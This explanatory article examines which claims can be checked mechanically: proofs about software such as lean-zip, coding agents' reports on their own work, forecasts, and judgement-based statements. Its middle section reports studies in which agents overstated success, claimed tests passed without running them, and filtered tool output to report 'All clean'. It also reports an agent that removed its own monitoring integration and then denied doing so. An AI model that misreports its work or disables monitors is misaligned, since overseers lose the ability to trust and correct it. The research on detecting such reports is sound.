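A compressor that returns every file unchanged would satisfy the equation for all data without saving any disk space. The real lean-zip does compress files, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that.

No compression program that restores every file exactly could also obey a rule that the compressed version must always be shorter. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, counting the empty file, so at least two files would have to share a compressed version, and the program couldn't restore both. A realistic rule would require the program to shrink the kinds of file people have. Running the program on a sample could measure that, but someone would have to choose the sample.

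Proofs about software can still be very valuable. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip with 105 million runs on random and malformed inputs. The Claude agent that ran the tests did not know the program came with proofs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, although such errors have occurred in ordinary versions of zlib for decades.

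The agent found two bugs outside the parts the proofs covered. One was in the code that reads archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte archive that listed an enormous file size could crash the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs need to run. A proof applies to a program's mathematical definition, so anyone who relies on the running program also has to trust the compiler and the runtime.

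The definition may also oversimplify the real program. Someone could define the averaging function in Lean using whole numbers of unlimited size and prove it correct for every pair, but the 32-bit version would still give −147,483,648 as the average of two large positive numbers.

### Which claims these checks can settle

| Claim | Mechanical check |
|---|---|
| The function returns 5 for 4 and 6 | Execution |
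| The new version runs 30% faster on these files | Execution, on a specified machine |
| Restoring a compressed file always gives back the original | Proof, for the program as defined in Lean |
| This formal statement follows from Lean's standard axioms | Proof, if the claim comes with one |
| The program is secure | None for the claim as a whole, though a proof can rule out particular faults |
| The formal statement expresses the original problem | None, unless people have already agreed on a formal version to compare it with |
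| This design is cleaner | None |
| This theorem is important | None |

A program can count the lines in two designs or measure how many parts depend on one another, but people have to decide which differences make a design cleaner. Correct mathematics can also be poorly organised. The Fermat proof is complete, but in a walk-through of it, Anthropic describes the code as mostly machine-written and not yet ready to be merged into Mathlib. Many of the changes in METR's studies weren't ready to merge either.

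A literature search can partly settle whether a theorem is new, since it may turn up an earlier proof. Judging how original the theorem is takes more expertise. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group has a property called soficity, and OpenAI published a proof that at least one does not. The group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio was stunned at first, according to Scientific American. After studying the proof as closely as he would a human one, he and some colleagues found it less novel than it had seemed, because it combined ideas already in the literature.

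How much experts value a proof also depends on what they want from it. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize Fermat's theorem at Imperial College London, called Claude's version an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" in comments to Anthropic. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Both judgements are reasonable, because mathematicians had known since 1995 that the theorem was true.

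## Which of an agent's statements about its own work can be checked against records?

When an AI agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report on what it did, what it found and what now works. People may read little else before accepting the work. A program can compare parts of the report with the agent's trace, the stored record of its actions, tool calls and results. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with such records and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

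### What a trace can settle

A trace can settle some statements completely, others only in part, and some not at all, as these invented examples show.

| Statement in the report | What a trace can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the test suite and it passed." | All of it | Nothing |
| "I did not change the configuration file." | All of it, if the trace is complete | Nothing |
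| "I reviewed every file." | Whether the agent opened every file | Whether it reviewed them properly |
| "I fixed the login problem." | Whether the agent changed the code, and which tests then passed | Whether every user can now log in |
| "A full disk caused the crash." | Whether the disk was full | Whether that caused the crash |
| "I took the safest approach." | Which approach the agent took | Whether it was the safest |

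To check an agent's statement that all tests passed, a program has to find the test command in the trace and confirm that it covered the whole suite and reported no failures. It also has to confirm that the code didn't change afterwards, because the result applies only to the version tested. To check a statement that the agent reviewed every file, the program can compare the project's list of files with the files that the agent opened. One unopened file refutes the claim, but a complete match doesn't fully confirm it, because the agent may have opened a file without reviewing it.

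Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, tried this kind of matching on SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions that developers recorded in their own projects. A model extracted about 20,600 claims from the agents' final messages. About 63% were about actions, 32% were about outcomes, and 5% were about things the agent said it had not done. For a claim that named a file or command, a program searched the log for that name. For a claim that the agent had left a file alone, the program looked for any logged action that touched it. Fixed rules like these produced 45% of the verdicts, and a model judge produced nearly all the others.

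That 45% probably overstates how many of the claims a program can settle. Finding a file's name in the log shows that the agent touched the file, but not that it made the change it described. The model judge was far too lenient to be a substitute. It found support for 67% of a sample of 99 claims, whereas a person reading the same logs found support for 36%. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files for text. Another reported creating a request to merge its changes, but its log contained no such action.

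An accurate report can still leave out most of the work. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report had four claims. On average, reports referred to 9% of the actions.

### How often reports misstate the work

Yang and colleagues took their 435 reports from the same collection, with at most one from each session. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier records, and another verified the labels. They didn't call a claim unfaithful just because the agent had never tested it. Of the 162 reports with an unfaithful claim, 100 had more than one. They also tested a detector on these reports, and its published accuracy figures imply that about 480 of 2,356 claims, or roughly one in five, were unfaithful. This estimate leaves out claims that the records couldn't resolve.

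Yang and colleagues also studied claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. Of the 339 they could classify, 69% overstated the success of the work, 13% misreported an observation, 12% gave a faulty technical explanation and 8% credited work or results to the wrong thing. A few claims fell into more than one category. The proportions could be different for errors that users didn't notice.

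Simple comparisons would expose some of these errors. One agent reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, but it had added only four, and counting the files gives 10. Another reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy", although the health check had showed an older version. Explanations are harder to check. An agent working on an audio player that made no sound blamed one component, but the records didn't show whether that component or something else was the cause. The records were too thin to classify another 56 claims, even though the agents had conceded a problem with every claim in this group.

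In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, agents claimed that the work was complete in all nine of the final reports that lacked support. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted failure or partial completion. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. A program could detect that by comparing the files.

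Error rates can be much lower for a single, narrowly defined statement. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examined the label "verified=true" and counted it as supported only if a relevant check had run after the last code change. The label lacked support in 22 of 510 runs (4%) with one setup and 32 of 510 (6%) with another. The reviewer was an AI assistant that could see the overall results, so these figures are less reliable than those from an independent human review.

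*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) checked 10 claimed fixes in a working system of several agents by looking for the code named in each claim and the place where the program used it. Four claims failed, but two of those gave the wrong location, so the fix may have existed elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues' detector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its warnings were correct. The same model found only 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. The detector can usefully direct a reviewer's attention, but it is still a model judge. Some of its disagreements with people were about how much a reader may infer. In one case, an agent reported that installing some packages had generated a particular file. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded. The researchers accepted that as sufficient evidence,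 but the detector required confirmation that the file existed.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a clear misstatement by an agent about its own work. While moving a program to new code, the agent removed the program's monitoring integration to match a reference version, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). When a user asked about this, the agent answered, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. The code change contradicts that answer, because the integration was in the program before the move and missing afterwards. Checking the word "enabled" requires a second record, such as a settings file showing whether the monitor had been switched on.

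### Grounded claims and true claims

Agents also report findings, which can match the trace and still be false. *AgenticFinBench*, published in November 2026, therefore gives each claim two separate verdicts. Its 230 questions come from real requests for financial information and analysis. It tests 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and records what it does.

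A model first extracts the factual claims from each answer, leaving out opinions, forecasts and descriptions of the agent's own process. The benchmark therefore tests what the agents found and not what they said they did. A second model then makes two decisions:

1. **Is the claim grounded?** Tool results, retrieved text or calculations in the trace must support every important part of it. The agent's own reasoning doesn't count as support.
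2. **Is the claim true?** The model uses reliable material from the trace and searches for more if that material is insufficient or conflicting. It marks the claim verified, refuted or unverified.

One agent wrote that US inflation averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970. The claim was grounded, because the agent had retrieved reading notes that gave this figure. It was also refuted, because the book the notes described gives about 2.5% for that period and assumes 3% for the future. Another agent correctly explained what "cost of capital" includes, but nothing it had retrieved contained the definition, so the claim was verified but ungrounded.

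The table shows five of the configurations. The last row is calculated from the published figures for all 18, which cover about 233,000 claims.

| Model and harness | Grounded | Ungrounded, verified | Ungrounded, unverified | Ungrounded, refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 96.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Pi | 85.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 83.8% | 14.8% | 1.4% | 0.03% |
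| Claude Opus 5.5, DSH | 43.7% | 46.9% | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 1.0% | 70.9% | 26.0% | 2.1% |
| **All 18 configurations** | **74.9%** | **19.2%** | **5.3%** | **0.5%** |

Most ungrounded claims were true, with the share ranging from 43% to 91% depending on the configuration, so it would be wrong to count every ungrounded claim as an error. Agents seem to answer easy questions partly from memory. On average, 36% of claims in answers to the simplest questions were verified but ungrounded, compared with 13% for the most complex.

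Only 231 grounded claims, about 0.1%, were refuted. That rate may be too low, because the model could reuse the same trace material when deciding whether a claim was true. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi had the highest share of grounded claims, but 42% of its answers contained at least one claim that was both ungrounded and refuted. Its answers averaged 127 claims each.

The two verdicts agreed with experts' labels about 92% of the time, roughly as often as the experts agreed with each other. But a model gives both verdicts, so neither is mechanical.

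*Beyond fabrication* (2026) used a stricter checker to try to trace 14,577 numerical claims in 99 papers by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. The checker certified 76% and 63% of the claims by the two OpenAI agents, but only 8% to 17% of those by each of the other seven agents. It certifies only about a third of the claims that can be traced, so a low share doesn't mean that an agent invented its numbers. An agent using Claude Opus 5.5 had 14% of its claims certified, although a model judge gave its papers high marks for integrity. The paper attributes the gap between agents to how traceable their numbers are, not to how easy their files are to read. But if the certifications are correct, the checker certified far more than a third of the OpenAI agents' traceable claims, so the layout of the files may also matter.

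### A proposal for auditing research agents

A log lists an agent's searches and calculations, but it may not show which of them a conclusion depends on. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research agent that set out to reduce the computation needed to train a model. Its experiments used 23% more computing operations, but it reported improved efficiency because accuracy had risen. The logs recorded what had run, but evaluators needed hours to work out how the agent had reached that conclusion.

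Rasheed and colleagues propose that research agents store a graph connecting each source to the reasoning steps that use it, and each step to the resulting claims. The links would also record whether one item supports or contradicts another. Four measures would then show how easy a report is to audit:

| Measure | Definition | What it takes to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims | A program, once the graph exists |
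| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations | A judgement on each citation |
| Contradiction transparency | Contradictions that the agent reports ÷ all contradictions among its sources | A search for every contradiction |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim | Timed trials with experts |

They suggest estimating audit effort by counting the steps and sources behind a claim, which is quicker than timing people as they check it. Their overall standard is that verifying a report should take far less effort than producing it.

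The paper illustrates the measures with a constructed example of one question, four sources and three claims, not with an experiment. An agent that hides its reasoning scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for transparency, while one that stores the graph scores 1 on all three. The first verdict in *AgenticFinBench* is similar to provenance coverage and has been tested, and researchers have also tested whether cited sources support claims. There appears to be no comparable test of the other two measures.

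If the agent writes the reasoning steps in the graph, those steps are further statements about its own work. A program can confirm that a path leads from a claim to a source, but not that the agent reached its conclusion by following that path.

### What the records must contain

A trace check needs a complete record, especially for statements about what an agent did not do. If the log omits the command that deleted a file, a program will wrongly confirm that the agent did not delete it. *Hearsay* (2026) found that 33 of 395 records written by agent harnesses would mislead a reader. Some had lost tool calls, and others had stored the harness's own messages as if the model had written them. One harness, SWE-agent, produced 31 of the 33, so the risk depends heavily on which harness is used.

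Incomplete records can also make an agent look worse. Seed-2.1-pro's grounded share of 1% in *AgenticFinBench* comes from a partial trace, and the agent may have retrieved much more evidence than the trace contains.

The agent must also be unable to alter the record. The usual safeguard is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) adds that each claim needs a record sufficient to settle it, and that detecting omissions requires a fixed list of expected records. For example, if 10 required tests are listed before the agent starts, a log with only nine results shows that one is missing. When the evidence is insufficient, the method withholds a verdict instead of counting the claim as confirmed.

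Even a complete and unaltered log may not contain enough to check an agent's claim if the agent controls what its tools print. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study ran a program that looks for faults in code, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The one remaining line showed how many files the program had checked and that it had made no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Running the program again on the delivered files, with its full output, would have settled the claim.

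## When can a forecast be checked?

An agent's trace can settle only claims about things that have already happened. A forecast can't be checked when an assistant makes it, but a later lookup may settle it if the forecast was specific enough.

### What a forecast needs

A program can resolve a forecast by lookup if the forecast has a date, a rule for which outcomes count, and a named source that will publish the result. Scoring the forecaster also requires a stated probability.

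Forecasts often leave out a detail needed to check them. One question in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) was whether "the US interest rate" would be lower on a given day. The question includes a date, but its wording doesn't specify which rate to check or which source to use. The central bank's rate could be lower that day while the average mortgage rate is higher.

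Even carefully written questions sometimes can't be resolved. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 14,073 questions about late 2025, based on news articles and company research. Only 1,499 passed automatic filters for ambiguity, resolvability, quality and duplication. An expert then tried to resolve 100 of these and had to annul three, two because the named source didn't publish the required data and one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions.

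Resolving a question isn't always mechanical either. Bosse and colleagues resolved questions using language models that searched the web, and the models got about 5% of the answers wrong. They had particular trouble with events that didn't happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list by the end of the year. A lack of news reports doesn't show that no names were added, so someone has to search the list itself. Another was whether a government web page would show certain grants during a set period, which can be checked later only from archived copies of the page.

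### Rewriting a vague forecast

Suppose an assistant tells a user on 1 December 2026 that "rates will probably fall soon". One resolvable version would be: "There is a 70% chance that the upper limit of the US Federal Reserve's target range for interest rates will be lower on 30 June 2027 than on 1 December 2026, according to FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis."

| The assistant's words | The rewritten version | What the assistant could have meant instead |
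|---|---|---|
| "rates" | The upper limit of the Federal Reserve's target range | Mortgage rates, or rates in another country |
| "fall" | Any reduction between the two dates | A large reduction, or a temporary one |
| "soon" | By 30 June 2027 | Within a month |
| "probably" | 70% | 55% or 90% |
| (nothing) | According to FRED | According to the user's own bank |

The assistant said none of the things in the middle column. If the Federal Reserve cuts its rate but mortgages become more expensive, the rewritten forecast comes true, although a user about to buy a house would reasonably think the assistant had been wrong. An evaluator could ask the assistant to fill in the details before anyone knows the outcome. That would at least test the assistant's own forecast, but not the one the user read.

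### Why one outcome says so little

Forecasting researchers usually score probabilities with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out.

The 70% forecast about interest rates would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if they fell and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they didn't. Neither result shows whether 70% was the right probability, because a 70% forecast allows for both. The score also depends on what probability the evaluator assigns to "probably". If rates fell, reading it as 55% would give a score of about 0.20, and reading it as 90% would give 0.01.

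Suppose the true chance was 70% and a rival forecaster said 60%. The rival would score 0.16 if rates fell and 0.36 if they didn't. The rival's forecast was worse, but it would get the better score if rates didn't fall, which had a 30% chance of happening.

Luck matters less with more forecasts. If each forecaster repeated their probability for 100 unrelated events, each with a true chance of 70%, the better forecaster would score better if more than 65 of the events happened, which has a chance of about 84%. With 500 events, the chance is about 99%. It takes this many events because the forecasters' expected scores, 0.21 and 0.22, are so close. It takes even more if the events are related, as they would be if all the forecasts were about the same central bank. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, describes the statistical power of its 50-round evaluation as marginal.

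A large set of outcomes can also show what kind of mistake a forecaster makes. Bosse and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration error is low if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Refinement is high if the forecaster gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. In Bosse and colleagues' set, 29% of the events happened, so a forecaster who said 29% every time would have no calibration error and no refinement, and would score about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134. The models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, which was too high overall, a bias that no single outcome could have revealed.

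### Investment reports after three and six months

The AI investment reports that Haque and colleagues tested for citation errors also contain forecasts. These can't be checked against the cited pages, but company results and share prices later showed whether many of them were right. Haque and colleagues compared the agents' forecasts with those in 100 reports by the two research firms' analysts, covering the same companies in two quarters of 2025.

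Each error in the table is the difference between the predicted and actual figures, divided by their average. A forecast of $110 million for actual revenue of $100 million therefore has an error of 9.5%. The last two columns give results after three and six months.

| Outline | Writer | Revenue error | Error in earnings per share | Target price reached | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
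| Firm A | OpenAI | 24.7% | 39.1% | 33%, 46% | 63%, 77% |
| | Gemini | 22.6% | 27.2% | 32%, 57% | 73%, 62% |
| | Perplexity | 23.9% | 33.6% | 29%, 56% | 68%, 72% |
| | Grok | 18.7% | 27.2% | 20%, 44% | 51%, 62% |
| | Firm A's analysts | 10.6% | 27.6% | 26%, 40% | 65%, 53% |
| Firm B | OpenAI | 20.4% | 34.6% | 32%, 52% | 82%, 71% |
| | Gemini | 16.9% | 23.8% | 22%, 48% | 50%, 75% |
| | Perplexity | 23.6% | 10.3% | 21%, 44% | 75%, 74% |
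| | Grok | 17.3% | 16.2% | 23%, 54% | 54%, 62% |
| | Firm B's analysts | 21.7% | 3.7% | 28%, 56% | 78%, 83% |

The professionals most clearly outperformed the agents with Firm A's revenue forecasts and Firm B's earnings forecasts. After six months, all four agents' share price forecasts had done better than those of Firm A's analysts on both target prices and direction, but worse than those of Firm B's analysts.

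These results depend heavily on the resolution rule. A target counted as reached only if the share price was at or beyond it when the period ended, so a price that passed the target in the second month and then fell back counted as a miss. Three months is also an early test, because analysts usually set targets for six to twelve months ahead. Every writer's success rate was higher at six months. Cautious targets are also easier to reach than bold ones.

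To measure direction, Haque and colleagues counted only reports whose target implied buying or selling the shares, not holding them. Their second measure compares each share with the wider market and penalizes costlier mistakes more heavily. On that measure, Firm A's analysts moved from third place to first at three months.

The direction figures need particular caution because the paper's tables disagree. With Firm A's outline, OpenAI's agent was right 63% of the time at three months according to one table and 80% according to another. Each writer also had at most 50 reports per outline, too few to tell whether most of the differences between these percentages are due to chance.

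The agents had another possible advantage. They wrote their reports after the professionals had published theirs, and in some cases after the companies had announced their results. Haque and colleagues told the agents to use only earlier information and found that nearly all the agents' citations met this requirement. But an agent could have seen a later figure without citing it.

### AI forecasters on live benchmarks

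Live benchmarks collect forecasts before anyone knows the answers. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced one that tests forecasts from 7 to 180 days ahead. It takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases such as FRED and Yahoo! Finance. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the system collects questions and results every night. A lookup check can resolve the database questions because their templates fix the date, rule and source in advance.

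AI forecasters have improved quickly on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) found that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, outperformed every model. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, measured their lead at 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on market questions.

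The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones. The benchmark adjusts for difficulty, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the adjusted comparison is an extrapolation. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, but the objection is sound. The institute itself warns that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

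FutureEval, a benchmark run by Metaculus, has people and AI systems forecast the same events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot in the latest round.

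In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The contest is open to people and bots, and AIs also came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions covered only about four months, and the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best.

These results are a good reason to take a new forecast from one of these systems seriously if it resembles the benchmark questions. They are a weaker reason to trust a passing remark in a chat. The best systems usually research a precise question at length before giving a probability, and ordinary models were about six months behind them in November 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

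### Forecasts that never resolve

A forecast can have a date, a rule and a source and still never get an answer, because it depends on a condition that isn't met. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions asked whether at least three US states would pay to keep national parks open if the federal government shut down. Without a shutdown, the question would have had no answer. Prediction markets refund bets when the condition isn't met, which is one reason they have been slow to offer such questions.

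Much advice depends on conditional forecasts. An assistant may predict that a user would earn more in one job and be happier in another. The user can accept only one offer, so at least one prediction can never be checked. A good record on ordinary forecasts doesn't establish that conditional ones are reliable. Astral Codex Ten reports that in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

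Counterfactuals are even harder to check because they are about what would have happened under a condition that wasn't met. If a patient recovers after treatment, no record can show whether "without treatment you would have got worse" is true. A clinical trial could show how often similar patients got worse without treatment, but not what would have happened to this one.

Even when a conditional forecast resolves, it may not show whether the condition caused the outcome. Suppose someone correctly predicts that the economy will be weak if the Democrats win an election. Voters may have chosen the Democrats because the economy was already weak, so the outcome wouldn't show that the victory harmed the economy.

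A counterfactual claim can be checked when someone can rerun the events, which is possible with software but not with an election or a patient's treatment. If an assistant claims that a program would have crashed without a repair, anyone with the old version can run it on the same input. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the same idea to test AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

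Long-range forecasts may resolve too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the forecaster. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. By then, the system will probably be long out of use. According to the system, the country also doesn't routinely measure how many people catch colds, so even in 2040 there may be no figure to look up. Someone could test forecasts about earlier steps, such as the approval of a vaccine by 2030, but getting those right wouldn't settle the original forecast.

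### How often do assistants make predictions?

No one appears to have counted how often AI assistants make predictions in ordinary use, or how many of those predictions could later be judged true or false. Fact-checking research often removes predictions before counting anything. *Real-time Claim Detection from News Articles and Retrieval of Semantically-Similar Factchecks* (2019) filters them out because nobody can fully check them before the event. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of real claims with evidence from the web, excludes speculation such as "the price of crude oil will rise next year".

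The closest available figure is for people, not AI systems. Predictions seem to make up about 1.2% of the sentences from political television programmes that annotators labelled for *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018). Assistants that give advice or write investment reports may well predict more often. Haque and colleagues counted forecasts, targets and company guidance in the AI reports, but only among the numerical claims that failed the citation check, where they made up 3% to 17%, depending on the agent. Some of those numbers were probably other people's forecasts. A claim that a company expects 5% growth can be checked against its announcement immediately, even though the growth itself can't be checked yet.

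## Which judgements and value claims remain, and can rubrics reduce them?

A forecast may become checkable once the outcome is known, but statements that depend on judgement stay uncheckable. In one week of Claude conversations in 2025, about 44% called mainly for answers that depend on judgement. Evaluators often try to reduce the judgement involved by splitting a broad question, such as whether a report is good, into a list of narrower ones called a rubric. This can bring automated grading closer to expert opinion, but a person or a model still has to judge most of the items.

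### Six kinds of judgement

Suppose a town plans to close its main street to cars, and a bakery owner on that street asks an assistant whether to support the plan. The reply might contain the following statements, which are invented for this example.

| Kind of judgement | Statement | What a check could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague comparison | "Traffic on the street is relatively light." | The number of vehicles a day | How many vehicles count as light traffic |
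| Interpretation and causal synthesis | "Closing its main street revived the next town." | Whether shops there sold more afterwards | Whether the closure was the reason |
| Relevance and weighing of evidence | "The survey of shoppers matters more than the traffic count." | What the survey and the count found | Which is the better guide to the bakery's future |
| Personal advice | "You should support the plan." | How many customers arrive by car | Whether the likely gain is worth the risk to this owner |
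| Taste | "The street would look better without cars." | How many parked cars would go | Whether that would look better |
| Moral or political value | "Pedestrians' safety should come before drivers' convenience." | Accident numbers and journey times | How much delay is acceptable to prevent an injury |

Vague comparisons are the easiest to make checkable, because a lookup can settle them once people agree on a threshold, such as 2,000 vehicles a day. But a traffic engineer and a parent with a pushchair might choose different thresholds.

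The claim about the next town depends on what would have happened without the closure, since sales there might have risen anyway, for example if a factory opened nearby. Records may cover the sales, the closure and the factory, but someone has to decide how much of the rise each event explains. Weighing evidence also takes judgement. A program could always prefer the larger sample, but that would be a mistake if the larger sample were a traffic count from a holiday week.

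Advice depends on facts about the owner that may not appear in the chat, and on aims she may not have settled. More information would help, but two owners with identical accounts could still reasonably choose differently.

People can agree on every fact and still disagree about taste or moral value. A poll could show that most residents prefer the street without cars, but that is a claim about the residents, not the street. Similarly, a lookup could show that the plan follows the council's written policy on road safety, but not that the policy is right.

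### When subjective wording lowers a score

VERIFY, the fact-checking system from Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, labels a statement "undecidable" if web evidence neither supports nor refutes it. Its score is the share of statements that the evidence supports, so undecidable statements lower a model's score. This helps to explain why, on the hardest prompts, a 2024 Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored higher than one with 405 billion (70.1% compared with 68.6%). The evidence refuted slightly fewer of the larger model's statements (7.0% compared with 7.8%), but more of them were undecidable (28.4% compared with 25.2%).

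The smaller model also did better on the moderate and easy prompts. Based on the published averages, if undecidable statements were excluded, the larger model would be slightly ahead on the hard and easy prompts and level with the smaller one on the moderate prompts.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read 30 cases in which the smaller model had the biggest lead and found that the larger model used more words such as "solid", "exclusive" and "well-known". For example, both models recommended the same guide to the Debian operating system. The smaller model called it a guidebook to the basics, which VERIFY marked as supported. The larger model called it a "solid foundation" for understanding the basics. VERIFY found a review that described the book as nice but short on depth, and marked the statement undecidable. A separate program classed 9.4% of the larger model's statements as subjective, compared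 with 7.5% of the smaller model's.

The label itself didn't cause the larger model's low score. FActScore and SAFE have no such label, and they also put the smaller model ahead in five of six comparisons. The result depends on whether a method treats a statement without clear support as a failure. A model could improve its score by leaving out all praise and criticism, but someone choosing a book probably wants to know whether it is any good.

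"Undecidable" also covers objective statements for which the search found nothing useful, so a second score in the same study counts an undecidable statement as only half an error. For the same reason, the share of undecidable statements doesn't measure how much judgement an answer contains.

### How many conversations call for judgement?

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied a random sample of 700,000 conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans from 18 to 25 February 2025. They had a small Claude model place each conversation on a four-level scale:

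| Level | Examples from the instructions |
|---|---|
| 1. Purely objective | Naming the capital of France; checking the syntax of a database query |
| 2. Mostly objective | Debugging a function; explaining photosynthesis |
| 3. Mostly subjective | Planning two weeks in Italy; designing a workout routine |
| 4. Purely subjective | Deciding whether to become a vegetarian or change careers |

The model placed 308,210 conversations (44.0%) at level 3 or 4. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that the model had correctly separated subjective from objective conversations 94% of the time. If all its errors ran in one direction, the true share could be as low as 38% or as high as 50%.

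Two samples from the following weeks, each at least as large, gave almost the same result, 42.8% and 43.1%. The share was 62.1% among 14,841 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an older model that people may have chosen for different tasks.

The 44% is a share of conversations, and most conversations contain many claims. A plan for two weeks in Italy counts as subjective, although a lookup could check its train times and opening hours. A debugging session counts as objective, even if the assistant calls one solution more elegant. The share of claims that need judgement could therefore be much higher or lower than 44%.

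Figures for single claims are lower, but they come from requests for facts, so they are weak evidence about career advice. The subjective shares of 7.5% and 9.4% for the Llama models are from FactBench, whose prompts Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose because the answers could be verified. In the investment memos that Luo and colleagues collected from 2026 models, 8% to 19% of claims fell outside factual verification.

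Huang and colleagues also found at least one value in 98.6% of Claude's contributions to the subjective conversations. They defined a value broadly, as any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to shape a response. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the subjective conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), so the 98.6% figure does not measure how often Claude made moral claims.

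Many of these values never appear as statements. When a user complains that a job doesn't suit them, an assistant may suggest asking for a different role, or using the job to learn new skills. According to the study, the first suggestion emphasizes personal agency and the second professional growth. An extractor that lists a reply's claims could miss the choice between these values because the assistant never states it. A percentage based only on stated claims therefore leaves out some of the judgement in an answer.

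### How a rubric works

A rubric lists features that a good answer should have, usually with a number of points for each. A grader decides which items the answer meets, and a program adds up the points:

score = points for the items met ÷ points for all items

Here is an invented rubric for the reply to the bakery owner.

| Item | Points | How to decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the council's traffic count, 1,900 vehicles a day | 1 | Text search |
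| Has no more than 300 words | 1 | Word count |
| Explains that vans could deliver only before 10 a.m. | 2 | A person or model, since the wording may vary |
| Weighs the survey fairly against the traffic count | 3 | A person or model |
| Suits an owner who can't afford a bad summer | 3 | A person or model |

No program could answer the original question, whether the advice is good. Programs can now check the first two of the rubric's five items, which together carry 20% of the points. The third still needs a reader, but people would probably agree on it. Most of the difficulty of judging the advice remains in the last two.

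The number of points each item carries can also change which reply scores higher. A reply that meets only the first three items scores 40%, and one that meets only the last two scores 60%. If every item carried one point, the first reply would score 60% and the second 40%.

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, applies this method on a large scale. It contains 5,000 conversations and involved 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and OpenAI found that the model agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

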